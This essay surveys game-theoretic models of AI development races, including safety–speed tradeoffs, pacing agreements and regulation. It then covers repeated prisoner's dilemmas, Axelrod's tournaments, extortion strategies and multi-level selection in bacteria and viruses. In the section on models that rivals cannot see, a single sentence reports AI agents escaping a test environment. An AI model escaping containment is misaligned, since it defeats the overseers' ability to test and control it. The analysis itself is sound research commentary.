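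Whether restricting computing power helps depends on the same critical number of firms. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also lowers the chance that AGI is disastrous when there are few firms, because they put some of the extra into safety, but raises that chance when there are many. A cap on computing power could therefore backfire in an industry with few firms, and Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors while giving those that remain more support. In the model, a cautious public project can also help in some circumstances, since private firms may respond to it by slowing down.

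A year earlier, Polborn (2025) had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the number of players in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*. In the model, each player decides how far to loosen the restrictions on its own technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but a catastrophe occurs if any player passes a threshold whose position nobody knows. A player that is more careful than the most reckless one lowers its own chance of winning without making anyone safer. All the players therefore end up equally reckless, at a level that depends on the one that most wants to win. Total recklessness is always an equilibrium, but there may be safer ones, so part of the problem is a lack of trust, as in a stag hunt.

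In this model, the danger is greatest with two competitors. Adding more makes them all more careful, because a small advantage is less likely to decide a crowded contest. This result follows from the model's equilibrium condition only if the keenest player values winning less than avoiding a catastrophe. If that player values winning more, three competitors are more dangerous than two.

The two models differ in how much of the danger one developer controls. If all developers are approaching the same hidden threshold, whoever goes furthest sets the risk for everyone and has to take all of it into account. If each developer has its own accidents, its share of the total risk shrinks as the number of developers grows, and so does its reason to be careful. Both models are plausible for AI. A flaw common to every large model would fit the first, and a mistake in one company's training or security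 would fit the second.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to quantify the second kind of race. He models the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. In the model, a catastrophe destroys everything the labs own, but each lab considers only its own contribution to the danger.

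| | Months to the end of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| **Two labs racing** | 28 | 53% |
| **Three labs racing** | 18 | 75% |
| **Four or five labs racing** | 15 | 81% |
| **Three labs, prize awarded by lottery** | 55 | 12% |
| **One common rule for all labs** | 69 | 6% |

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of the contest so that three labs would choose to race at that speed, so these figures are not forecasts. The differences between rows are more informative. If the prize went to a lab at random, the risk would fall from 75% to 12%, even though each lab still counted only a third of the danger from its own speed. If each lab counted all of that danger but still competed for the prize, the risk would fall to 33%. The two forces multiply each other, so removing either one greatly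 reduces the risk.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm that can convincingly commit itself to caution leads its rivals to slow down too. Gan is less hopeful about what one firm can achieve alone. In Gan's model with three labs, the rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab would keep without it, and by speeding up if it is worth less. Even when they slow down, risk falls much less than it would under a rule that binds all three.

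### What makes the models so bleak?

Much of the danger comes from assuming that one winner takes nearly everything. A developer that would still have a good business after coming second has little enmity, in the sense of the 2013 model, and a leader with a lead of 0.3 can maintain full safety once enmity falls to 0.3. According to an essay in Lawfare, AI is more like this than talk of a race suggests, because rivals quickly copy one another's methods and AI products have few network effects (the advantage a telephone network gets from already having many users). In Gan's model, making an early arrival half as decisive lowers the risk from 75% to 49%. But having several winners doesn't guarantee safety. Polborn's contest can also be read as a contest for market share, and players are just as reckless there if a slightly stronger product wins a much larger share.

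Gan goes further and asks what would happen if every lab published its capability findings at once. No lab could then get ahead, and all of them would slow to the pace set by the common rule. A permanent tie is safe here, though a tie was the worst case in 2013, because labs that share every finding can't break the tie by cutting corners as the 2013 teams could. In practice, labs would publish late and withhold some findings, and foreign rivals would read whatever they published.

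The models also treat safety mainly as something that slows a team down. Suppose precautions slowed a team only half as much, so that its score was *c* − *s*/2. By the same reasoning about the follower, the leader would choose a safety level of 2Δ/*e*, and the chance of disaster with a lead of 0.3 at full enmity would fall from 70% to 40%. If precautions didn't slow teams at all, nobody would skimp on them. Customers who pay for reliability help offset the slowdown, at least for precautions that also make a product more reliable.

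Better safety methods may reduce risk less than expected, because developers may respond by going faster. Stafford and colleagues find that a safer technology can even raise the total risk, because a state may use a more powerful version than it would otherwise have dared to. In Gan's model, the labs also speed up, but the risk still falls. If safety research produced 25% more knowledge, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% at the original speed, but only to 66% once the labs sped up. If the labs learned nothing about safety in the extra time, slowing down would only prolong the danger, and in Gan's model even the common rule would not make them do it.

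The 2013 model has no outside intervention. Suppose a regulator could measure safety and forbid anything below 0.5. A leader ahead by 0.3 could then choose a safety of 0.8, because the follower would have to go below 0.5 to win. At full enmity, the chance of disaster would fall from 70% to 20%. The minimum would prevent the worst behaviour and also stop the follower from undercutting the leader, so the leader could be safer than the law requires.

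That result depends on regulating safety itself, which is harder to measure than spending on safety. In Gan's model, making every lab devote 25% of its computing power to safety, instead of 5%, lowers the racing risk only to 54%, because the labs put all the rest into capability. If they devoted as much to safety but also shared a limit on capability research, the risk would be 4%. Gan therefore doesn't expect much slowdown from the White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, which provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed. States have no regulator above them, and a RAND model of countries weighing a first-mover advantage against the dangers of AGI suggests that their incentives will keep favouring acceleration.

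Finally, real developers can watch one another and change their minds, which may make them slower than they ought to be. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can make firms rush to release AI, but can also make them hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments at no risk to themselves. In the model in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two rational firms that can immediately see when the other stops will not race forever, provided the danger eventually outweighs what either could gain by continuing alone.

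## Can rivals hold back without an outside enforcer?

A developer that cuts corners on one model will face the same rivals again with the next. In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, the players have no later chance to punish defection. If they play repeatedly, each can make future cooperation depend on what the other does now. That may be enough to keep both cooperating without a government or court.

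### The weight of the future

Game theorists label the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma with four letters. *T* is the temptation to defect against a cooperator, *R* the reward for mutual cooperation, *P* the punishment for mutual defection, and *S* the "sucker's payoff" for cooperating alone. The usual values are 5, 3, 1 and 0.

Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever, a policy known as grim trigger. Let *w* be the weight a player gives to the next round relative to this one. Cooperating forever is worth *R* + *wR* + *w*²*R* + …, or *R*/(1 − *w*). Defecting brings *T* now and *P* in every later round. Cooperating is therefore at least as good if

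*R*/(1 − *w*) ≥ *T* + *wP*/(1 − *w*), which simplifies to *w* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With the example payoffs, *w* must be at least 2/4, or 0.5. A defector gains 2 points once and then loses 2 points in every later round. At *w* = 0.5, the weights on the later rounds add up to 1, so the loss cancels the gain. The two herders whose cows are worth 2 each need a weight of only a third, because they lose more from mutual overgrazing relative to what either gains by cheating.

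The weight *w* depends on patience and the chance of meeting again. If a player discounts next year's profit by 10% and thinks there is a 30% chance that the rivalry will be over by then, *w* is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63.

A high enough *w* makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Constant mutual defection is also an equilibrium, because neither player gains by being the only one to cooperate. At *w* = 0.9, a grim-trigger player expects 30 points against another grim-trigger player and 9 against someone who always defects. A player who always defects expects 14 and 10 against the same opponents. These payoffs make the repeated game a stag hunt, in which neither player gains by cheating a cooperator, but each needs to trust the other to cooperate.

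### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers to submit computer programs to play the repeated game against one another. Fourteen programs entered the first tournament, along with one that moved at random, and each pair played 200 rounds. Anatol Rapoport's Tit for Tat, the shortest program, won. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's last move. Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament with 62 entries, and Tit for Tat won again.

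Tit for Tat cannot outscore an opponent in a single game, since it never defects more often than the opponent does. It won on total score because it led to so much mutual cooperation, while more aggressive programs did badly against one another. None of the top eight programs in the first tournament defected first.

The ranking depended on who else had entered. A more forgiving program that retaliates only after two defections in a row would have won the first tournament. The biologist John Maynard Smith entered it in the second, where it came 24th because other programs exploited its delay in retaliating.

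Tit for Tat also needs a higher *w* than grim trigger does. An opponent who alternates between defecting and cooperating scores 5 and then 0, which is worth 5 over two rounds. Steady cooperation is worth 3 + 3*w*, so *w* must be at least two thirds for the opponent to gain nothing by alternating.

### Where reciprocity breaks down

Axelrod's programs saw every move correctly. If one of two Tit for Tat players defects by mistake, the other retaliates, the first retaliates for that, and they keep taking turns defecting. A second mistake may restore cooperation or leave both defecting. Over a long game with rare mistakes, the pair averages 2.25 points a round, no better than two players who choose their moves by coin toss. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund showed in 1992 that a more generous version does better. With the example payoffs, it forgives about one defection in three. If it forgave more,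 opponents would profit by defecting on purpose.

Mistakes matter more in larger groups. If each player makes a mistake in 1% of rounds, at least one mistake occurs in about 2% of rounds with two players, 10% with ten, and 63% with a hundred. Retaliation in a group also harms players who did nothing wrong. If one of ten herders adds a cow and another adds one in response, the other eight suffer from both. A fine would punish only the offender, but the group would need someone to collect it.

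Secrecy raises the weight *w* that cooperation requires. If the others take *L* rounds to notice a defection, the defector collects *T* for *L* rounds before the punishment starts, and the condition becomes *w*^*L* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*). With the example payoffs, *w* must be at least 0.5 if the others notice after one round, 0.71 after two and 0.93 after ten.

Cooperation is even harder to sustain when both players know which round is the last. Neither can be punished later for defecting in that round, so both defect. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Axelrod's second tournament avoided this problem by ending games at random. An AI developer that expects its next model to settle the race is in the same position as a player in the last round, even if its rivals expect the race to go on for years.

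### Extortion

In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson found that a player in the repeated game who remembers only the previous round can force a fixed relation between the two players' long-run scores, whatever the other player does. Three decades of work on the game had missed this. Some strategies that do this are extortionate, because they make the player's gain over the mutual-defection payoff a set multiple of the opponent's.

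To gain three times as much as its opponent, the extortioner cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after cooperating alone, 7/26 after defecting alone, and 0 after mutual defection. The opponent scores highest by always cooperating. The extortioner then averages 3.73 points per round and the opponent 1.91, which are 2.73 and 0.91 more than the 1 point each would get from mutual defection. The opponent can punish the extortioner only by accepting an even lower score.

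Christoph Adami and Arend Hintze objected in 2013 that extortion does badly once it becomes common, because two extortioners who meet get 1 point each. In the same year, Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin showed that generous strategies from the same mathematical family do well in large populations. Christian Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund found that extortion can still succeed in very small populations, where outscoring a rival matters more than scoring well. That exception may matter for an industry with a handful of leading firms. In a 2014 experiment by Hilbe, Torsten Röhl and Manfred Milinski, volunteers resisted extortionate computer programs by withholding full cooperation, even though this cost them money, and generous programs earned more than extortionate ones.

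### Two firms and a moving threshold

In a standard repeated game, every round is the same, but AI capabilities accumulate, and the danger from a reckless year may last into the next. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model this in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* with two firms that can each choose any speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing) and change it at any time. In their earlier *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stopped could not start again.

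A safety threshold, representing progress in safety research or in institutions' readiness, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. Neither firm is in danger while the more capable firm's capability is at or below the threshold. Once it is above, both firms face a chance of disaster per unit of time, which rises or stays the same as the gap widens. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profit rises by α for each unit of its own capability and falls by a smaller amount, β, for each unit of its rival's.

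Suppose that racing adds one unit of capability a year, which raises a firm's own profit by 40% and lowers its rival's by 30%. If both race, their profits grow by 10% a year. If the threshold moves at half speed and both firms pace themselves along it, their profits grow by 5% a year. They discount future profits at 15% a year. (These numbers are invented, and the percentages are continuous rates.)

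A profit that grows at rate *k* and that its owner discounts at rate *r* is worth 1/(*r* − *k*) times its current annual amount. Pacing is therefore worth 1/(0.15 − 0.05), or 10 years' profit at the current level. Racing means faster growth, but the hazard acts like a higher discount rate. If the hazard is a constant λ whenever the firms are above the threshold, racing is worth 1/(0.15 − 0.10 + λ). In symbols, joint pacing beats joint racing if

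*r* − *g*(α − β) < *r* − (α − β) + λ, which simplifies to λ > (1 − *g*)(α − β).

Here that means a hazard above 5% a year, which is the extra growth that racing brings. The discount rate cancels out.

A second cutoff comes from a leader whose rival will race no matter what. If the leader slows to the speed of the threshold, it removes the hazard for as long as it stays ahead, but it gives up 20 percentage points of growth a year, half of the 40. Slowing together costs each firm only 5 points, because each also gains from the other's slowdown. A leader will therefore slow down alone only if the hazard is above (1 − *g*)α, or 20% a year. The two cutoffs mark out three regions:

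| Hazard per year | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Which plan can sustain itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **4%** | 11.1 | 10 | Only racing |
| **10%** | 6.7 | 10 | Either |
| **25%** | 3.3 | 10 | Only pacing |

In the middle region, the firms are in a stag hunt. Both would prefer to pace, but neither can make that happen by slowing down if the other will race regardless. In the pacing plan, a firm that is ahead slows down, its rival catches up at full speed, and they then move along the threshold together. A grim trigger, with racing as the punishment, also works in this region. It works whenever the firms value pacing at least as much as racing, because each firm immediately sees the other speed up, so a cheat gets no head start.

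At a hazard of 4% a year, two racing firms have a one-in-three chance of disaster within ten years, and disaster is eventually certain if they never slow down. They still prefer racing because it is worth 11.1 years' profit, while pacing is worth only 10. Neither firm is forcing the other to race, so there is no tragedy of the commons between them, and being able to make binding agreements would change nothing. The tragedy is for people outside the firms who would suffer in the disaster but have no share in the profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would pace more readily if they also counted society's losses.

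Even if the firms cooperate, they may not be cautious. In part of the middle region, which includes the 10% example, both firms can earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing.

Firms that have already gone far past the threshold may do better to keep racing than to pause. Suppose they are level with each other, the hazard is 10%, and they are one unit of capability past the threshold. They would have to pause for two years while safety caught up, and would face the hazard throughout. Pausing is then worth 7.6 years' profit, more than the 6.7 from racing on. If they are two units past the threshold, the pause takes four years and is worth only 6.2, so they keep racing. Pausing is the better choice only if it takes less than about three and a quarter years.

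Faster safety research shortens such pauses and lowers both cutoffs. If the threshold moved at 0.8 of full speed, the cutoffs would fall from 5% to 2% and from 20% to 8%. Patience favours pacing only if the hazard grows with the gap, because a patient firm gives more weight to the greater dangers later in the race.

The model's most generous assumption is probably that both firms know where the threshold is. Real developers disagree about how much capability is safe. If one firm thought the threshold was higher than its rival did, it could believe it was pacing while the rival believed it was racing. A grim trigger would then start a race that neither firm wanted, much as a mistake sets off retaliation between two Tit for Tat players.

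### Models that rivals cannot see

Developers also use models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it, and assume that rivals see only deployed models. A firm that secretly speeds up can then race ahead for the whole lag before its rival reacts. By then it has a lead it can keep, because the rival can't go faster than full speed.

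With the example's numbers and a 10% hazard, cheating on a pacing agreement is worth 6.7 years' profit if there is no lag, plus another year's profit for each year of lag. Pacing is worth 10 years' profit, so the agreement holds for lags of up to about three years and four months. At a 6% hazard, where the firms only slightly prefer pacing, it holds for lags of up to only about eight months. The agreement holds at any lag if the hazard is above 20%, and fails even with no lag if the hazard is below 5%. Joint racing remains an equilibrium however short the lag is.

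This gives firms that want to pace themselves a reason to let outsiders see their internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest an embedded evaluator from an organisation such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. The evaluator's reports on that progress would in effect shorten the lag. However, Fudenberg and Koh's model assumes that a system creates no danger until its developer deploys it, and the OpenAI agents that escaped a test environment are a reason to doubt that assumption.

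### When does caution spread by imitation?

Researchers and firms may copy whoever seems to be doing well, and evolutionary game theory studies which behaviour spreads when they do. LaCroix and Mohseni (2020), in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, apply it to codes of ethics for AI research, which ask people to accept a disadvantage and usually carry no penalty for refusing. They cite a survey that counted 84 such documents and a study that found ethical codes had almost no effect on technology professionals.

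In the model, 100 researchers work in randomly assigned groups, such as laboratories. Everyone starts with 1 unit, and a researcher who follows the code gives up a fraction *c* of it. Nobody loses anything more if enough of the group follow the code, but if too few do, everyone in the group loses a fraction *m* with probability *r*. The values of *m* and *r* are the researchers' beliefs, which may be wrong.

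A researcher's choice changes the outcome only if the group is exactly one follower short. Following the code is therefore worthwhile if the chance of being decisive, multiplied by *rm*, is greater than *c*. Suppose half the group must follow the code for it to work, and *rm* is 0.5. If half the population already follows it, the chance of being decisive is 38% in a group of 4 and 18% in a group of 20, so following it is worthwhile only if *c* is below about 0.19 in the small group and 0.09 in the large one. If only a tenth of the population follows it, the chance is still 24% in a group of 4, but about 0.003% in a group of 20. Cooperation can therefore start from a few people when groups are small, but rarely does when they are large.

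LaCroix and Mohseni conclude that codes should not be burdensome, that small groups should adopt them voluntarily, and that drafters should not bundle many demands together. They also want the risks assessed accurately, because researchers who underestimate them won't cooperate. Their advice about small groups rests on the model's assumption that a group's failure hurts only its own members. That may be true of damage to a laboratory's reputation, but if one laboratory's disaster would harm everyone, splitting the industry into small groups doesn't make any laboratory bear more of the damage.

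*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race between developers who are always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe (following Tit for Tat). Unsafe developers move *s* times as fast as safe ones, but with probability *p* they suffer a setback that wipes out their gains.

In a short race, the final prize outweighs anything that developers earn along the way. Two safe rivals can each expect half the prize. Two unsafe rivals reach it *s* times as quickly but keep it only with probability 1 − *p*, so their payoff per round is *s*(1 − *p*) times as large. Both do better by being safe if *s*(1 − *p*) < 1, or

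*p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

Safety needs a higher risk than that to spread. Count half the prize as 1. A safe developer gets 1 against a safe rival and 0 against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets 2*s*(1 − *p*) against a safe rival and *s*(1 − *p*) against an unsafe one, or 3*s*(1 − *p*) in total. If the two kinds are equally common, imitation favours safety only if 3*s*(1 − *p*) < 1, or

*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

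If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, the two boundaries are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, safety spreads by itself. Between 33% and 78%, recklessness spreads even though all the developers would do better if everyone were safe, and Han and colleagues see a need for regulation in this range. Below 33%, developers do better on average by taking the risk, so Han and colleagues argue that enforcing safety would reduce welfare. But they measure welfare by the developers' own payoffs, which leave out any harm to outsiders.

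Reciprocity doesn't move these boundaries. A developer who stays safe until a rival cheats has already fallen behind by the time it responds, and in a short race the first lead decides who wins the prize. In a long race, income earned during the race matters more, and safe and conditionally safe developers usually do well. The chance of exposure also matters then, because an unsafe developer earns nothing in a round in which others catch it. Adding developers widens the range of risks in which unsafe development spreads against their common interest, because a larger field is more likely to include someone willing to neglect safety.

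### How people played

The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han gave people similar choices. The main analysis covers 338 participants recruited online and paired at random. Each pair played at least five rounds, after which the game had a 20% chance of ending each round. In each round, players earned 1 point each if both chose the safe option and 2 each if both chose the unsafe one. If their choices differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. Whoever had moved furthest by the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. A winner who had a setback lost everything earned in the race.

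On those round-by-round payoffs alone, two unsafe players do better than two safe ones, so the dilemma comes only from the risk of a setback. Over an average game of nine rounds, two players who are always safe can expect 59 points each. Two who are always unsafe can expect 61 each if the maximum risk is 10%, 27 if it is 60%, and 7 if it is 90%. Participants chose unsafe development 64% of the time at the lowest risk and 56% of the time at each of the two higher risks. Many pairs therefore earned less money than they could have if both had played safe.

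The odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.3 times as high when the opponent had just made one. This is only a correlation, but it looks like the reciprocity in other repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments, where people often play something close to Tit for Tat.

The prize at the end makes unconditional safety easy to exploit. Against an opponent who always plays safe, a player can choose unsafe development once, play safe from then on, and win by half a step. In a nine-round game with a maximum risk of 60%, that one choice carries a setback risk of under 7% and raises the player's share of the prize from half to all of it. A player who copies the opponent can recover the half step in the next round, but only by taking a risk too.

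Fernández Domingos and Han compared four policies: always playing safe, always playing unsafe, and copying the opponent after either a safe or an unsafe start. Copying after a safe start was the only equilibrium when the maximum risk was 90%, but it was not an equilibrium at 10% or 60%. It works at 90% partly because the loser of this race can't suffer a setback, so a player who stays half a step behind a reckless rival is safe. A developer that fell behind in a race towards a shared disaster would not have this protection.

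In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), language models play similar races. The models differ in how they respond to risk, to their opponents and to being ahead. Describing the same game in a different but equivalent way can also change how a model plays later. In races with three to five players, adding players does not consistently make the models more or less careful.

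## How can cooperators spread when cheats beat them inside every group?

Tit for Tat requires a player to remember its partner's last move. Bacteria and viruses have little ability to do this, yet many of them cooperate. Some bacteria, for example, release molecules that collect iron for every cell nearby. A cell that releases none still gets the iron without using resources to make the molecules, so it should leave more descendants than the cells around it. Biologists call such a cell a cheat, though the term doesn't imply intent.

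As with the herders, cheats do better than cooperators inside any one group, but groups of cooperators do better than groups of cheats. Whether cooperation spreads depends on which difference is larger, and we can calculate this for a simple case.

### Two groups of a hundred

In a hypothetical population, two groups have 100 organisms each. Cooperators make up 80% of group A and 20% of group B, so half of the whole population cooperates. Each organism leaves offspring of its own type and then dies. If *p* is the cooperators' share of a group, each cooperator in it leaves 5*p* offspring and each cheat leaves 1 + 5*p*. A cheat therefore always has one more offspring than a cooperator in the same group. But both types have more offspring when more of their group cooperates, from 1 each in a group of only cheats to 5 each in a group of only cooperators.

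| | Offspring per cooperator | Offspring per cheat | All cooperators' offspring | All cheats' offspring | Cooperators' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Group A** | 4 | 5 | 320 | 100 | 80% → 76% |
| **Group B** | 1 | 2 | 20 | 160 | 20% → 11% |
| **Both together** | | | 340 | 260 | 50% → 57% |

The cooperators' share falls in both groups but rises overall because group A has grown to 420 and group B only to 180. Group A started as half of the population and now makes up 70% of it, so its higher share of cooperators has more weight in the overall figure. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

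Suppose group A instead starts with 60% cooperators and group B with 40%. The groups are now more alike, but the costs, the benefits and the overall starting share are the same as before. In group A, 60 cooperators leave 3 offspring each and 40 cheats leave 4 each, so the cooperators' share falls to 53%. In group B it falls to 31%. The two groups together again produce 600 offspring, but only 260 are cooperators, so the overall share drops from 50% to 43%.

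### Assortment

Cooperators do worse when the groups are similar, because cheats then benefit from nearly as much cooperation as cooperators do. With the 80/20 split, the average cooperator lives in a group that is 68% cooperators, and the average cheat in one that is 32% cooperators. The average cooperator therefore has 5 × 0.68 = 3.4 offspring, and the average cheat has 1 + (5 × 0.32) = 2.6. With the 60/40 split, those shares are 52% and 48%, so the average cooperator has 2.6 offspring and the average cheat has 3.4.

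Assortment is the tendency of cooperators to interact with other cooperators more often than they would by chance. It is 36 percentage points in one case here and 4 in the other. Cooperating leaves an individual with 1 fewer offspring, and each extra percentage point of cooperators in its group adds 0.05 offspring, so cooperators gain overall only when assortment exceeds 20 points.

Assortment doesn't require organisms to recognise one another. Nahum, Harding and Kerr (2011), in *Evolution of Restraint in a Structured Rock–Paper–Scissors Community*, describe interaction between genetic relatives as one of the most obvious ways it can arise. If offspring stay near where they were born, relatives become neighbours, so a cooperator's neighbours will tend to be cooperators too.

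Whether cooperators or cheats do better can depend on whether they are mixed. *Evolutionary principles and synthetic biology* (2012) describes a virus engineered to carry a gene for an enzyme that strips the protective capsule from its host bacterium. The engineered virus multiplied more than an ordinary one when the two were grown separately, but less when they were grown together, because the ordinary virus could then use the enzyme without the burden of producing it.

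### Why the groups have to re-form

Suppose groups A and B start with 80% and 20% cooperators, never mix, and can grow without limit. The cooperators' overall share rises from 50% to 57%, 63% and 64% in the first three generations, then falls to 60%, 53% and 45%, and keeps falling. It rises at first because group A outgrows group B. Once nearly everybody is in group A, its faster growth can no longer offset the cheats' steady gains inside it.

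Pooling everyone and dividing them up again can restart the process, but only if the new groups differ from one another. Random groups of 100 would all be close to the average, and the share of cooperators would average only 1 percentage point higher in a cooperator's group than in a cheat's. Groups with few founders work much better. If *n* organisms picked at random start each group and multiply equally before their behaviour makes any difference, each founder's descendants make up 1/*n* of its group and the rest descend from other randomly picked founders, so the gap is 1/*n*. Cooperators gain with four founders, where the gap is 25 points, break even with five and lose with six.

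Chuang, Rivoire and Leibler (2009), in *Simpson's Paradox in a Synthetic Microbial System*, built a living version of this example with two strains of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Producers make a signalling molecule that leaks out and switches on antibiotic resistance in both strains, while nonproducers don't make it. The researchers mixed the strains in a range of proportions, let the mixtures grow, and then moved them into a medium containing the antibiotic for 12 to 13 hours. Nonproducers grew faster than producers in every mixture, but mixtures that started with a larger share of producers grew more (correlation 0.988). When the researchers pooled ten mixtures, the producers' overall share had risen by an average of 10.5 percentage points.

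The researchers had chosen those proportions by hand, which favored the producers. So they also took a half-and-half mixture and diluted it heavily into 288 wells, so that the cells founding each culture were random. When the average number of founders was small enough, the producers' overall share rose. In a longer run, the producers started at 10% of the population, with an average of two to three founders per well. The researchers pooled all the wells after each round and diluted them again. After five rounds, more than 95% of the cells were producers.

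Timing also mattered, because the producers' advantage disappeared if the cultures grew until they ran out of room. By then, a culture that started with 20% producers was about as large as one that started with 80%. *Interactions mediated by a public good transiently increase cooperativity* (2018) reports a similar limit in a soil bacterium that naturally makes an iron-collecting molecule. Groups with more producers grew faster at first, so producers gained overall. But as the molecule built up, adding more of it helped less and less, and the gain was temporary.

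### The Price equation

In 1970, George Price published an equation that separates the gain from competition between groups from the loss inside them. For groups that start at equal size, it is

*w̄* Δ*p* = Cov(*wᵢ*, *pᵢ*) + E(*wᵢ* Δ*pᵢ*).

Here *pᵢ* is the cooperators' starting share of group *i*, Δ*pᵢ* is the change in that share, and *wᵢ* is the group's growth, or offspring per member. On the left, *w̄* is the average growth of the groups and Δ*p* is the change in the cooperators' overall share. E means the average over all groups. Cov is the covariance, the average of *wᵢpᵢ* minus the product of the averages of *wᵢ* and *pᵢ*. It is positive if groups with a larger share of cooperators tend to grow more.

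| | 80% and 20% | 60% and 40% |
|---|---|---|
| **Growth of groups A and B** | 4.2 and 1.8 | 3.4 and 2.6 |
| **Between groups: Cov(*wᵢ*, *pᵢ*)** | +0.36 | +0.04 |
| **Within groups: E(*wᵢ* Δ*pᵢ*)** | −0.16 | −0.24 |
| **Sum** | +0.20 | −0.20 |
| **Change in overall share (sum divided by 3)** | +6.7 points | −6.7 points |

Making the groups more alike hurts cooperators because it cuts the difference in growth between the groups from 2.4 to 0.8. It also puts more cooperators and cheats in the same groups, which creates more opportunities for cheating.

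Multi-level selection is the analysis of natural selection in these two parts. The equation holds for any population whose numbers someone has already counted, but it only describes the change and doesn't explain why a group with more cooperators grows faster.

### Hamilton's rule

W. D. Hamilton had approached the problem from the side of the gene a few years earlier. A gene that makes its carrier help others can spread if the help goes to others who carry the same gene. His rule is that helping spreads if

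*rb* > *c*,

where *c* is the number of offspring the helper gives up, *b* is the number that the recipients gain, and *r* is their relatedness. Relatedness measures how much more likely a recipient is to carry the gene than a random member of the population. For full siblings in most animals it is one half. An animal that gives up 1 offspring so that a sibling can have 3 more therefore helps its genes along, since 0.5 × 3 is more than 1. If it did the same for a first cousin, with a relatedness of one eighth, the gene would lose.

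In the two-group example, a cooperator gives up 1 offspring and adds 5 to its group as a whole. If we count the cooperator as one of its own recipients, relatedness equals the assortment gap, which is 0.36 with the 80/20 split and 0.04 with the 60/40 split. So *rb* is 1.8 in the first case and 0.2 in the second, while *c* is 1 in both. The rule correctly gives a rise in the cooperators' overall share in the first case and a fall in the second.

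That is no coincidence. Write *V* for the variance of the cooperators' share among groups, a measure of how much the groups differ. It is 0.09 in one case and 0.01 in the other. The between-group part of the Price equation is then (*b* − *c*)*V*, and the within-group part is −*c*(0.25 − *V*). Cooperators gain overall if

(*b* − *c*)*V* > *c*(0.25 − *V*), which simplifies to (*V*/0.25)*b* > *c*.

*V*/0.25 is 0.36 in one case and 0.04 in the other, which is *r*. (The 0.25 is the overall share of cooperators times that of cheats, 0.5 × 0.5.)

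### Who competes with whom?

Suppose each group lives in a place that can feed only 100 individuals, so both groups shrink back to 100 after breeding. The cooperators' overall share is then the average of 76% and 11%, or 44%, which is a fall even with the 80/20 split. Group A's extra offspring all died competing with one another, without displacing anyone in group B.

In 2004, Ashleigh Griffin, Stuart West and Angus Buckling tested this in *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a bacterium that infects the lungs of people with cystic fibrosis. The cooperators released pyoverdin, a green molecule that collects iron. The cheats were a mutant strain that made none and formed white colonies. Each population began as half cooperators and half cheats, spread across 12 tubes. In some populations a single clone started each tube, which made relatedness high, and in others two clones did. The researchers also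 varied how they started each new round, either pooling all the tubes, so that a tube with more bacteria contributed more, or taking the same number of colonies from every tube.

After six rounds, or about 42 generations, cooperators had done better when relatedness was high and when tubes were pooled, which let productive tubes contribute more. Relatedness mattered less when every tube contributed equally. The cooperators' share rose significantly only when high relatedness was combined with pooling. Of the other three combinations, the cheats' share rose in two and there was no significant change in the third. Together, relatedness and the scale of competition explained 94% of the variation in the cooperators' success.

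These results suggest that living among relatives is not always enough for cooperation to thrive. Staying close to home makes neighbours more related, but it also makes them compete for the same food and space, and the two effects can cancel out.

### Prudent viruses and greedy ones

Local hosts are something like a pasture for a virus that kills them. If the virus uses them up too quickly, it leaves fewer descendants than a slower virus would have in the same place.

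*Experimental Demonstration of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a textbook note on work that Paul Turner and Lin Chao published in 1999, describes how such greed can evolve. They took a virus that had usually infected bacteria one to a cell and grew it for 250 generations at a higher density, with about five viruses in each cell. A strain evolved that competed much better inside a shared cell but spread less efficiently. It had about a twofold advantage over its ancestor when rare and a smaller one when common. Greed can evolve in shared cells because the harm it does is spread across unrelated viruses, whereas a virus alone in a cell suffers all of it.

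Benjamin Kerr and colleagues asked in 2006 whether the pattern of movement between groups could keep cheats from taking over. They grew *E. coli* and T4, a virus that kills it, in many small cultures and moved samples between them. Some viruses, which they called rapacious, displaced "prudent" ones in a shared culture, but prudent viruses produced more offspring when they had a culture to themselves. Prudent viruses dominated when migrants could go only to nearby cultures, and rapacious ones evolved when migrants could go anywhere. Rapacious viruses soon run short of hosts unless they can travel far enough to keep finding fresh ones.

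*Unrestricted migration favours virulent pathogens in experimental metapopulations* (Eshelman, Vouk and colleagues, 2010) found that mutations in a single gene made T4 compete better but produce less. These mutants were more common where migration was unrestricted.

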